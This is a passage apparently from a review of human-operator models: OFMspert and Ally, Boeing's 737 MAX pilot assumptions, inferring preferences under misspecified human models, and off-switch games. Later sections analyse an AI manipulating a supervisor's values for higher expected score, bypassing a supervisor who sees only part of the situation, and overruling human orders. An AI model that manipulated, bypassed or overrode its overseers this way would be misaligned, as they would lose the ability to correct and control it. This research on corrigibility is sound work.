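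The operators' reports are also not necessarily more accurate than the expert's judgments. People asked "Why?" may come up with a reason on the spot. The experimenter had to interpret what they said, and sometimes inferred an intention from what the operator did with the information afterwards, much as OFMspert does. OFMspert sometimes agreed less with the operators than with the expert. For reconfiguring equipment, agreement was 91.2% with the expert and 60.8% with the operators, although the second figure comes from only 23 actions. The rate for the page of pending requests is even less certain because it averages one operator's zero matches in three with the other's four in six.

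Averaging over all the actions would have hidden most of this. If each type of action counts equally, OFMspert agreed with the expert 70% of the time and with the operators 79% of the time, and the two experiments appear to have similar results. Mitchell's later summary, *OFMspert*, calls the program's understanding "quite impressive". That is fair for the commands, but an assistant that used page requests to decide whether an operator was neglecting a task would have relied on the weakest part of the model.

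Both experiments compared one interpretation with another. Comparing the inferences with what the operators did next would also have been useful. If OFMspert infers that someone is looking for a replacement recorder, a command to replace the recorder should usually follow. If no such command follows, either the inference was wrong or the search failed, and the researchers could often tell which from the log.

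### Does a better model make a better assistant?

Even a perfect model of the operator might not help the operator. The Georgia Tech group learned this from a tutoring program based on a model of the same job. People who trained with the tutor did no better than people who spent the same time playing with the simulation, and on some measures they did worse. Mitchell suspects the tutor didn't help because about five hours of training was too short, and because it taught one task at a time while the real job involves several at once.

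OFMspert did better in its own trial as an assistant. The group added the ability to carry out commands and called the result Ally. An operator could ask Ally to do something small, such as check whether a recorder was free for the next three minutes, or hand over a whole job, such as answering a request for a contact and configuring the equipment. Ally also looked for faults without being asked and reminded the operator of overdue requests. It gave each reminder only once, to avoid nagging an operator who had ignored a request on purpose. Ally did not replace failed equipment until the operator told it to.

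Ten Air Force cadets ran the simulated station with Ally and with a trained human assistant. They took part in 24 sessions of about 45 minutes each, eight of which provided the data for the comparison. Of 16 performance measures, 14 showed no significant difference between the two kinds of team. On the other two, operators did better with Ally, responding faster to software failures that cut off the data and correctly answering more requests for unscheduled contacts.

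*ALLY*, a summary of the work, concludes that operators did at least as well with the program as with a human assistant, and sometimes better. The data support this only loosely. The researchers counted a difference as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, so across 16 measures, one or two such differences would be likely even if the assistants were equally good. With only ten operators, the trial could also have missed a modest disadvantage to using the program. The trial does show that a program with a detailed model of the operator's job could take a human assistant's place without an obvious loss, at least in a simulation and with people who had practiced using it.

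The number of correct responses for unscheduled contacts was larger even though planning was what Ally did worst. To say whether a contact was possible, Ally had to estimate how long the operator would take to issue the command. If the operator took longer than that, the equipment might no longer be free. This estimate was a small explicit model of the operator, and it was sometimes wrong. Ally also checked only one time window, so it could reject a contact that would have been possible thirty seconds later. The operators knew about these mistakes and checked Ally's answers, and Mitchell credits the extra checking for the larger number of correct responses.

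So the team's success on this task depended partly on people knowing where the program was weak. A better planner might have reduced Ally's errors but also led the operators to stop checking. The trial included only four recorded sessions with Ally, probably too few to show whether people would have kept checking anyway.

### Why models of whole jobs are hard to test

OFMspert's tests were unusually thorough for a model of a complicated job. *Issues and Research Recommendations* states that validating such a model requires several independent studies, on a variety of human-machine systems, showing that its most important predictions closely agree with what people do. In 1990 no comprehensive operator model met this standard. According to the chapter, one probably wouldn't soon, because each study would have to follow a large system for a long time, at great expense.

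Another difficulty, besides cost, is that researchers had validated most of their models on one task at a time, but a person's performance on one task may depend on the others. Switching between steering, recognizing a pattern and solving a problem may make someone worse at all of them. Doing one task can also help with another if both require the same information. Combining a good model of alarm detection with a good model of decision making therefore doesn't necessarily produce a good model of an operator who has to do both. The chapter recommends starting with well-tested models, combining them gradually, and testing each combination where possible.

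Models of supervisors are harder still to test because supervisors often do nothing visible for long periods. A pilot produces a continuous record of stick movements, but a supervisor watching an automatic process may touch nothing for an hour. The log would look the same whether the supervisor was following every reading or thinking about something else. An overseer of an AI system may be in this position most of the time. Engineers could introduce faults to see whether the overseer notices, but this would measure how well people watch when faults are common, and they may watch less closely when faults are rare.

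Few outsiders examine the models either. According to the chapter, hardly anyone used the large models apart from their builders and associated groups. Potential users didn't want to spend time learning a model before it had been shown to be useful, which couldn't happen until people used it.

The chapter also proposes judging a model more practically, by whether it has repeatedly given satisfactory answers to real engineering questions. The user decides whether the answers are good enough, and needs comparisons with experimental data to do so. This test is reasonable for a question such as which of two displays leads to fewer errors, because engineers soon find out if the answer was wrong. It works much less well for rare emergencies, because an assumption about how a crew will respond to an unusual failure can appear in safety assessments for years without anyone learning whether it is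 true.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing's safety assessment included a model of the pilots, relying on them to recognize and correct an MCAS malfunction. MCAS itself was conventional automation that followed fixed rules and had no model of the pilot.

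Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines, which tended to raise the nose in some conditions. It operated during manual flight with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after the pilots released the switches.

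In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it should not, the crew would easily recognize the problem, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the abnormal forces on the controls, and follow the emergency procedure they had memorized. Boeing told the NTSB that it made these assumptions for all its aircraft models when it assessed hazards of this kind. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed them.

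Boeing tested the assumptions on pilots in a flight simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the engineers didn't simulate anything that might have caused the movement, so the test left out the other warnings that a false sensor reading would have triggered on the real aircraft. The control column would have shaken, as it does when the aircraft is close to stalling, and the crew would have seen messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

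Based on the assessment, Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating implied that the failure would be rare and might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. The rating determined which safety requirements the equipment, procedures and training had to meet, so an error in the model of the pilot could affect the design of the aircraft.

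Three crews faced the failure, and each responded differently. The first crew, from the Indonesian airline Lion Air, faced it on the flight before the first crash. They countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain switched off the electric trim, then switched it back on. The problem returned, so the captain switched the trim off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

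The next Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft on October 29, 2018. The control column began shaking at takeoff, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed. Over the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. As Boeing had assumed they would, the crew kept relieving the forces on the controls, but they never treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer, the failure for which they had a procedure. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize a continuous movement as that failure, but this movement stopped whenever the pilots responded and then started again, so it may have looked like something else.

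Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false sensor reading and tell pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The third crew, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, had the same problem on March 10, 2019. They discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data also suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

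The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. Pilots under stress tend to focus on a few things, and competing warnings can delay their response or lead them to deal with the wrong problem first. The NTSB compared the crashes to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out what had gone wrong.

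Boeing had tested its human model on people, but in the wrong conditions. The simulator test showed how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer alone. In service, the false sensor reading moved the stabilizer, shook the column and made the instruments disagree, and for its safety assessment Boeing needed to know how pilots respond to all three together. Running the same test with a hundred more pilots would have made Boeing more certain of how they respond to the stabilizer alone, but would not have shown how they respond to the combination. A developer could easily make the same mistake with an AI system's overseers by testing whether people catch a single planted error in a quiet room and then relying on them to catch one during an outage.

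The missing alerts are only part of the explanation. The NTSB notes that design, training and previous experience can all affect how pilots respond to a failure. The first Lion Air crew had much the same warnings as the second but landed safely. This variation is a problem for the assessment, which assumed that every trained crew would respond in the same way.

The industry had known about this weakness since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and aircraft manufacturers found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The study also called for better ways to check assumptions about how people respond to failures. By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but the certification process still did not require them.

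In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany a failure, and should change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem. The FAA should also develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were that the FAA set standards for systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first when several alerts go off together, and then require such systems.

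The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020, after requiring changes to MCAS. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA also required revised emergency procedures and simulator training. The software changes make safety depend less on how pilots respond, and the training is meant to bring their responses closer to what the designers assume.

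## Inferring what people want when the model of their behavior is wrong

People could check Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilots because a flight recorder shows what a crew did. Nothing records what a person wants, so an AI has to infer it from the person's choices, using a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the AI may predict every choice correctly and still pursue the wrong goal.

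### A worked example

Suppose a plant supervisor regularly has to choose between patching a leaking valve, which silences the alarm tonight and is worth 2 to the supervisor, and fully repairing it, which prevents trouble next month and is worth 5. At the end of a shift, next month seems far away, so the repair counts for only about 12% of its worth in the supervisor's decision. An AI assistant that knows none of this tries to learn the supervisor's values in four steps.

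1. It observes choices. The supervisor picks the patch 80% of the time.
2. It assumes a rule that links choices to values. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which for two options is

   P(patch) = exp(beta × V(patch)) / [exp(beta × V(patch)) + exp(beta × V(repair))]

V stands for an option's value, and beta for how reliably the person picks the better option. The assistant sets beta to 1, so the rule gives V(patch) − V(repair) = ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39. Because the patch appears to be better by 1.39, the assistant orders a patch for every leak.

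Each patch leaves the supervisor 3 worse off than a repair would have. Without help, the supervisor chose the repair one time in five and lost 2.4 on average. With the assistant's help, the supervisor never gets the repair, so the average loss rises to 3.

The assistant cannot detect its error from the data. The repair counts for 0.61 in the supervisor's decision, so the patch leads by 1.39, and under the Boltzmann rule, that lead gives an 80% chance of choosing the patch. More data only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong estimate. The standard error falls from 0.25 after 100 choices to 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate stays near 1.39, while the true difference is −3.

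Many other combinations of values and habits fit the same choices:

| Patch is worth | Repair is worth | How the supervisor chooses | Patches chosen | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | Boltzmann rule, no bias | 80% | patch |
| 2 | 5 | counts later benefits at 12% | 80% | repair |
| 2 | 2 | counts later benefits at 31% | 80% | neither |
| 2 | 3.39 | tends to pick the worse option (beta = −1) | 80% | repair |
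| 0 | 0 | wants neither, patches four times in five from habit | 80% | neither |

If the records mix several supervisors, the 80% could also come from four who always patch and one who never does.

The assistant could try to narrow this down by asking the supervisor to choose a month ahead, when both benefits are still distant. If the supervisor now picks the repair, the second row looks right. But the supervisor might instead have no bias and simply value patches more at the end of a shift than when planning. To rule that out, the assistant has to assume that a repair's worth doesn't depend on when the supervisor is asked. That is a sensible assumption about values, but no choice the supervisor makes can confirm it.

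### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, to make the task as easy as possible.

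Even this knowledge doesn't rule out any reward function. For any reward function and any pattern of behavior, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward, like the supervisor in the last row of the table.

Scientists often face several explanations that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

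- The person wants nothing and just behaves that way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do. Every action they take has a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0.
- The person is perfectly irrational, always picks the worst action, and hates everything they do.

The absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation that fits the person's behavior can be. In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the behavior, so a program for the explanation is almost a program for the behavior. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior, and each absurd explanation is only a few lines of code longer than that description.

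Another explanation predicts the same behavior as the correct one. It reverses both the rewards and the planner, so the person dislikes whatever they really like but aims for the lowest reward. The program for this explanation is only slightly longer, so an AI that prefers simpler explanations can't even tell whether people are pursuing what they want or avoiding it.

The last step, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a sensible explanation needs, such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so an explanation has to include judgments that the behavior doesn't contain. Even if the conjecture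 is false, the sensible explanation only ties in complexity with the three absurd ones and with its own reversal, so simplicity still wouldn't favor it.

A more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann answer by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. However, anyone who designed a language to favor the correct explanation would already have to know that explanation.

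An assistant that believes the supervisor wants patches and one that believes the supervisor wants repairs can make identical predictions but order different work. This kind of ambiguity can be harmless in other fields. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, notes that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. For an AI acting on inferred preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that implies a large worst-case loss: whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

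An appendix describes how an AI could exploit uncertainty about its supervisor's real values. Suppose that serving the supervisor's present values would score 10. The AI could also persuade the supervisor to care only about a quiet alarm panel, which is easy to provide. That outcome scores 8 by the present values and 200 by the new ones. If the AI thinks there is even a 2% chance that the new values are the real ones, its expected score from persuading the supervisor is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 200 = 11.84, which is higher than the 10 it expects from serving the present values.

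### Replies to the argument

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about values and rationality, which they call normative assumptions, that they did not get from observing behavior. If they are right, an AI can infer what people want only if its designers first give it some such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones will be enough. The supervisor example gives this hope some support, because assuming that a repair is worth the same no matter when one asks was enough to decide between two rows of the table.

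Another reply is to look at how a person decides as well as what they do, as Georgia Tech's researchers did when they asked operators to explain their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If an observer could see that Alice had calculated the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more likely. But the observer would need to know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody can yet read a human brain that well.

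A third approach is to let the AI learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, assuming that a person's biases stay the same across tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that the group concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the gain over assuming the Boltzmann rule was also very small. Shah's group attributed the small gain to its neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation would. If so, better networks could help, but the AI would still need a starting assumption.

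### When a wrong model is worse than none

The impossibility argument covers every possible reward function, including ones no designer would consider. In practice, designers choose a roughly correct model of behavior, and the question is how much the remaining error matters.

Chan and colleagues studied this with simulated people, because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true values. The simulated people plan with a standard equation in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The researchers altered one part of the equation at a time. For example, leaving out later rewards makes a simulated person shortsighted, and exaggerating the probability of the most likely outcome makes them overestimate their control over events.

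When the AI assumed that people with one of these biases followed the Boltzmann rule, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behavior and keep its initial beliefs. Likewise, if the plant assistant had ignored the supervisor's choices and tossed a coin for each leak, it would have lost 1.5 on average instead of 3.

When the AI knew the bias, some biased people were easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed, so the AI learned almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same if speed mattered little to them, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. Out of four possible sets of preferences, the AI gave the true one an average probability of about 25% for the farsighted driver,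 no better than a guess, and about 50% for the shortsighted one.

Random mistakes can also be informative. If someone always picks the better of two options, their choices show only which one is better. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse option less often when the difference in value is larger, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the difference is.

The AI needs a precise model of a bias to benefit fully from it, but a rough model may be enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength led to much better inferences than using the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the plant assistant knows that the patch is worth 2 and that the supervisor neglects later benefits, but thinks the supervisor gives them a weight of 20% instead of 12%. It then values the repair at 3.07, well below 5 but still high enough for it to order the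 repair. Any assumed weight below 31% leads to the right decision.

These simulated people each had only one bias, and most were in environments with at most a few dozen locations. A real supervisor may be shortsighted, overconfident and tired at once. The simulations are strong evidence against treating the Boltzmann rule as a safe default, but weaker evidence that a rough model of one bias will be enough for a person with several.

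### Whether small errors stay small

No model of people will be perfect, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a nearly correct one can lead an AI to infer values far from a person's true ones. They measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behavior, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows when the person often takes actions to which the model gives a low probability. Their theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any model, any set of observed actions and any error limit, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model's error stays within the limit but the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible.

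In one example, the only action is choosing a number between 0 and 1. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, with one exception. If a certain value of theirs is almost zero, they become a billion times more likely to choose a number in one extremely narrow interval. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still choose from it only about one time in a thousand, so the AI's model of them is almost right. But a number from that interval is overwhelming evidence that the value is almost zero. If the AI observes such a number, it infers something else because it doesn't know about the exception.

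Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the point where somebody happens to observe them. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases, and proved that under it

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the assumed values move away from the best fit. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter of that lowers this limit to about 0.1.

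The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes someone less likely to take an action, raising the reward further never makes them more likely to take that action. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. The condition has to hold for the real person as well as for the model, and nobody can check that without knowing how the person would behave if they had different values.

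The supervisor example involves a large error in the model of behavior, not a tiny one with huge consequences. With the true values of 2 and 5, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the supervisor will choose the patch 5% of the time, but the actual rate is 80%, a divergence of almost 2. The assistant never noticed this discrepancy because it adjusted its estimates of the values until the predictions matched the behavior. For the same reason, the bound can't be used to detect such errors. Calculating the divergence requires the person's true values, which the AI is trying to infer.

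In experiments with small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, inferences about what a simulated person wanted improved steadily as the model came closer to that person's behavior. The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and used it as a stand-in for the true human. The AI's error in inferring where the player wanted to land fell smoothly as its model of the player shifted from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation.

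One advantage of this test is that the researchers knew the right answer, since the game showed players where to land. But the AI had to infer only one number, and the improved models were mixtures that already contained the correct model. The result suggests that a better model of human behavior helps if someone can build it. It provides little evidence about an AI that has to infer hundreds of values from people whose biases nobody has measured.

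Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic in two papers published in 2023 and 2024. They worked out which departures from the standard models an inference can tolerate and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors, for example when the model has the wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person marks down later rewards. This doesn't contradict the bound, because Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine a single reward function if the model were right. An AI with few unknowns and varied observations is closer to the case Hong and colleagues studied, while one that has to work out everything a person cares about is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

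### Options the person never considered

An AI can be wrong about which options people were choosing from, as well as about how they choose between them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the same shelf has a cheaper pack with more peanuts. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

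The Boltzmann rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the shopper prefers the flashy pack by 2 and that they prefer the plain one by 2. A shopper who saw both packs would buy the flashy one 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both, one purchase of the flashy pack makes it 88% sure that they prefer it. But if the shopper saw only the flashy pack, they would have bought it in either case, and the robot should have stayed at 50%.

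Like shoppers, overseers often choose only among the options they know about. A supervisor may approve a plan because the screen showed no other, or because they didn't know they could send it back. An assistant that treats the approval as a choice of that plan over every other it could have proposed will learn a preference the supervisor doesn't have.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch in grid worlds where a person shows a robot a route past lava to a goal, and the robot then acts on what it has inferred. The researchers measured how much worse it did than a robot with the correct list of options, on a scale where reaching the goal earns 2.

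| Robot's list of options | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too short | yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | no | 0.228 |
| Partly different | no | 2.059 |

Most mismatches did little harm on average, and a list of routes that was too long sometimes helped by making the robot more confident of the truth. The mismatch in the last row is the dangerous one, with a worst-case loss of almost 25. In that case, the person may have only bad routes to choose from and pick the least bad. If every route on the robot's list is better than that one, the robot infers that the person deliberately picked the worst route available. In one example, it inferred that the person wanted to travel as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

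Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, because a list that includes all of the person's real options can't produce this reversal as long as the person had at least two unequal ones. That seems right for avoiding disasters, but a list that is too long can still cause errors, as it did when the robot in the supermarket learned something false about peanuts. A list that leaves out real options is easier to catch, because if a person does something that isn't on it, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

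These figures come from randomly generated lists. Freedman and colleagues also tested one realistic bias, in which a person considers only routes that end at the goal. The best route in that world avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it. They demonstrated a long route through lava instead, and the robot lost 0.67.

### Language models' expectations of people

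A language model also relies on an implicit model of people when it predicts what they will choose. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models of that time on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, for which there was data from real people. A perfectly rational player, in the simple sense used here, picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize times its probability.

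People's choices matched the rational ones only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choices but only 0.61 with what people actually chose. Without this reasoning, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.48, so reasoning made the predictions far more rational but only somewhat more accurate. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people actually chose.

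In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had the models infer preferences from choices. The models had to judge how strongly someone's choice of one group of candies over others suggested that they liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's rankings of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the rankings of people who had done the same task and 0.95 with those of a rational model. People also assume that others choose rationally, even though they don't always do so themselves.

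This agreement makes the error hard to notice. Human reviewers can catch an inference that seems strange to them, but a manager who reviewed the plant assistant's conclusion that the supervisor prefers patches might well find it convincing, because the manager would have drawn the same conclusion from the same records.

The figures describe models from the spring of 2024. Tests of later models have mostly measured how the models themselves choose instead. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost exactly as an expected-value calculator would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also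 found that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains by default. But a model that chooses rationally can still know that people don't.

A guessing game comes closer to testing predictions. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins, so a good guess depends on what the others will do. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play against opponents described to match the people in earlier experiments. Against undergraduates, who had guessed 36.7 on average, every model guessed lower. GPT-4o averaged 22.0, Claude Sonnet 4 16.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 2.8. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to consider their opponents more sophisticated than human players do.

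That isn't necessarily a mistake. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so GPT-4o came close to the winning number, and much closer than the average student. When the target was half the average, the winning number was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 came close with 12.7, and GPT-4o guessed too high. Only Gemini and Llama were clearly too low both times, as if they expected students to reason further ahead than students do. The instructions also told each model that it had the same abilities as its opponents, so some of the guesses may have been attempts to imitate a student instead of beat one. On this evidence, the overestimate that Liu and colleagues found persisted in some models from 2025 but not all.

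## Judging whether a human correction should be followed

When an overseer tells an AI to stop, either the AI was about to do something harmful or the overseer is making a mistake. The AI uses its model of the overseer to judge which is more likely. If the model underestimates the overseer's reliability, the AI will override good corrections, and if it overestimates it, the AI will follow bad ones.

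### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI that could disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it alone. In their game, an AI considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth to them.

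Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A person who never errs allows the good action and vetoes the harmful one, so asking yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The AI gains by leaving the switch alone because the person's decision reflects information the AI lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

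Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the action is good or harmful, asking yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p = 8 − 12p

This is more than 4 only if p is below 1/3.

| How often the person errs | Asking yields | Chance of harm after a veto | Average value of ignoring the veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | 8 | 100% | −20 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 69% | −10.8 |
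| 1/3 | 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 27% | +1.8 |

The last column shows why the limit is 1/3. A veto from someone who errs 10% of the time raises the estimated chance of harm from 20% to 69%, so the AI should stop. If the person errs 40% of the time, the estimate rises only to 27%, and the action is still worth taking on average.

Now suppose the person errs 10% of the time but the AI's model of the person puts the rate at 40%. The AI expects 3.2 from asking and 4 from acting, so it acts without asking, and the person gets 4 on average instead of 6.8. The mistake also tends to persist, because an AI that never asks collects no evidence about how good the person's answers are. If the person instead errs 40% of the time and the AI puts the rate at 10%, it asks when it should have acted alone, and the person gets 3.2 instead of 4. In this example, too little trust lowers the average by 2.8 and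 too much lowers it by 0.8, though with other numbers too much trust could be the worse mistake.

The AI's own confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. An AI that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from asking, and any chance of a mistaken veto is a pure loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

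gain from asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is the value of the information, which grows with the AI's uncertainty and is zero if the person's decisions don't depend on the action's value. The second term is what the AI would lose if the overruling were random.

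Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI doubt everything. Suppose they set it to assume a 50% chance of harm when the real chance is 20%, and the person errs 40% of the time. The AI estimates that acting is worth −5 and asking is worth −1, so it switches itself off. The person gets 0 instead of the 4 that acting would have been worth on average.

### A person who sees only part of the situation

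In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI may then do better by not asking, even if the person reasons perfectly. In their example, someone wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code for the job. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, but not which system the code suits. The AI knows what the code suits but not what the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

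| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person must decide based only on which system the computer has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on the old system and +2 on the new one, so the person agrees only on the new one. The average payoff over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new system, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

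The AI could avoid the problem by telling the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. But in some of their games, if the person has a little more information, or the AI a little less, the best policy is for the AI to ask less often. A supervisor who reads only a one-page summary is much like the person in the example, and an AI that models this correctly has a reason to bypass the supervisor. Bypassing the supervisor does no harm as long as the AI is right about what the supervisor wants, which is an assumption built into the game.

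### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives repeated orders from a person, rather than vetoes. The AI estimates the person's values from the orders so far and does whatever its estimate favors, even if that contradicts the latest order. If its model is right and the person sometimes errs, this AI does better on average than one that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The less reliable the person, the more the AI eventually gains by overruling them, although it also takes longer to learn their values.

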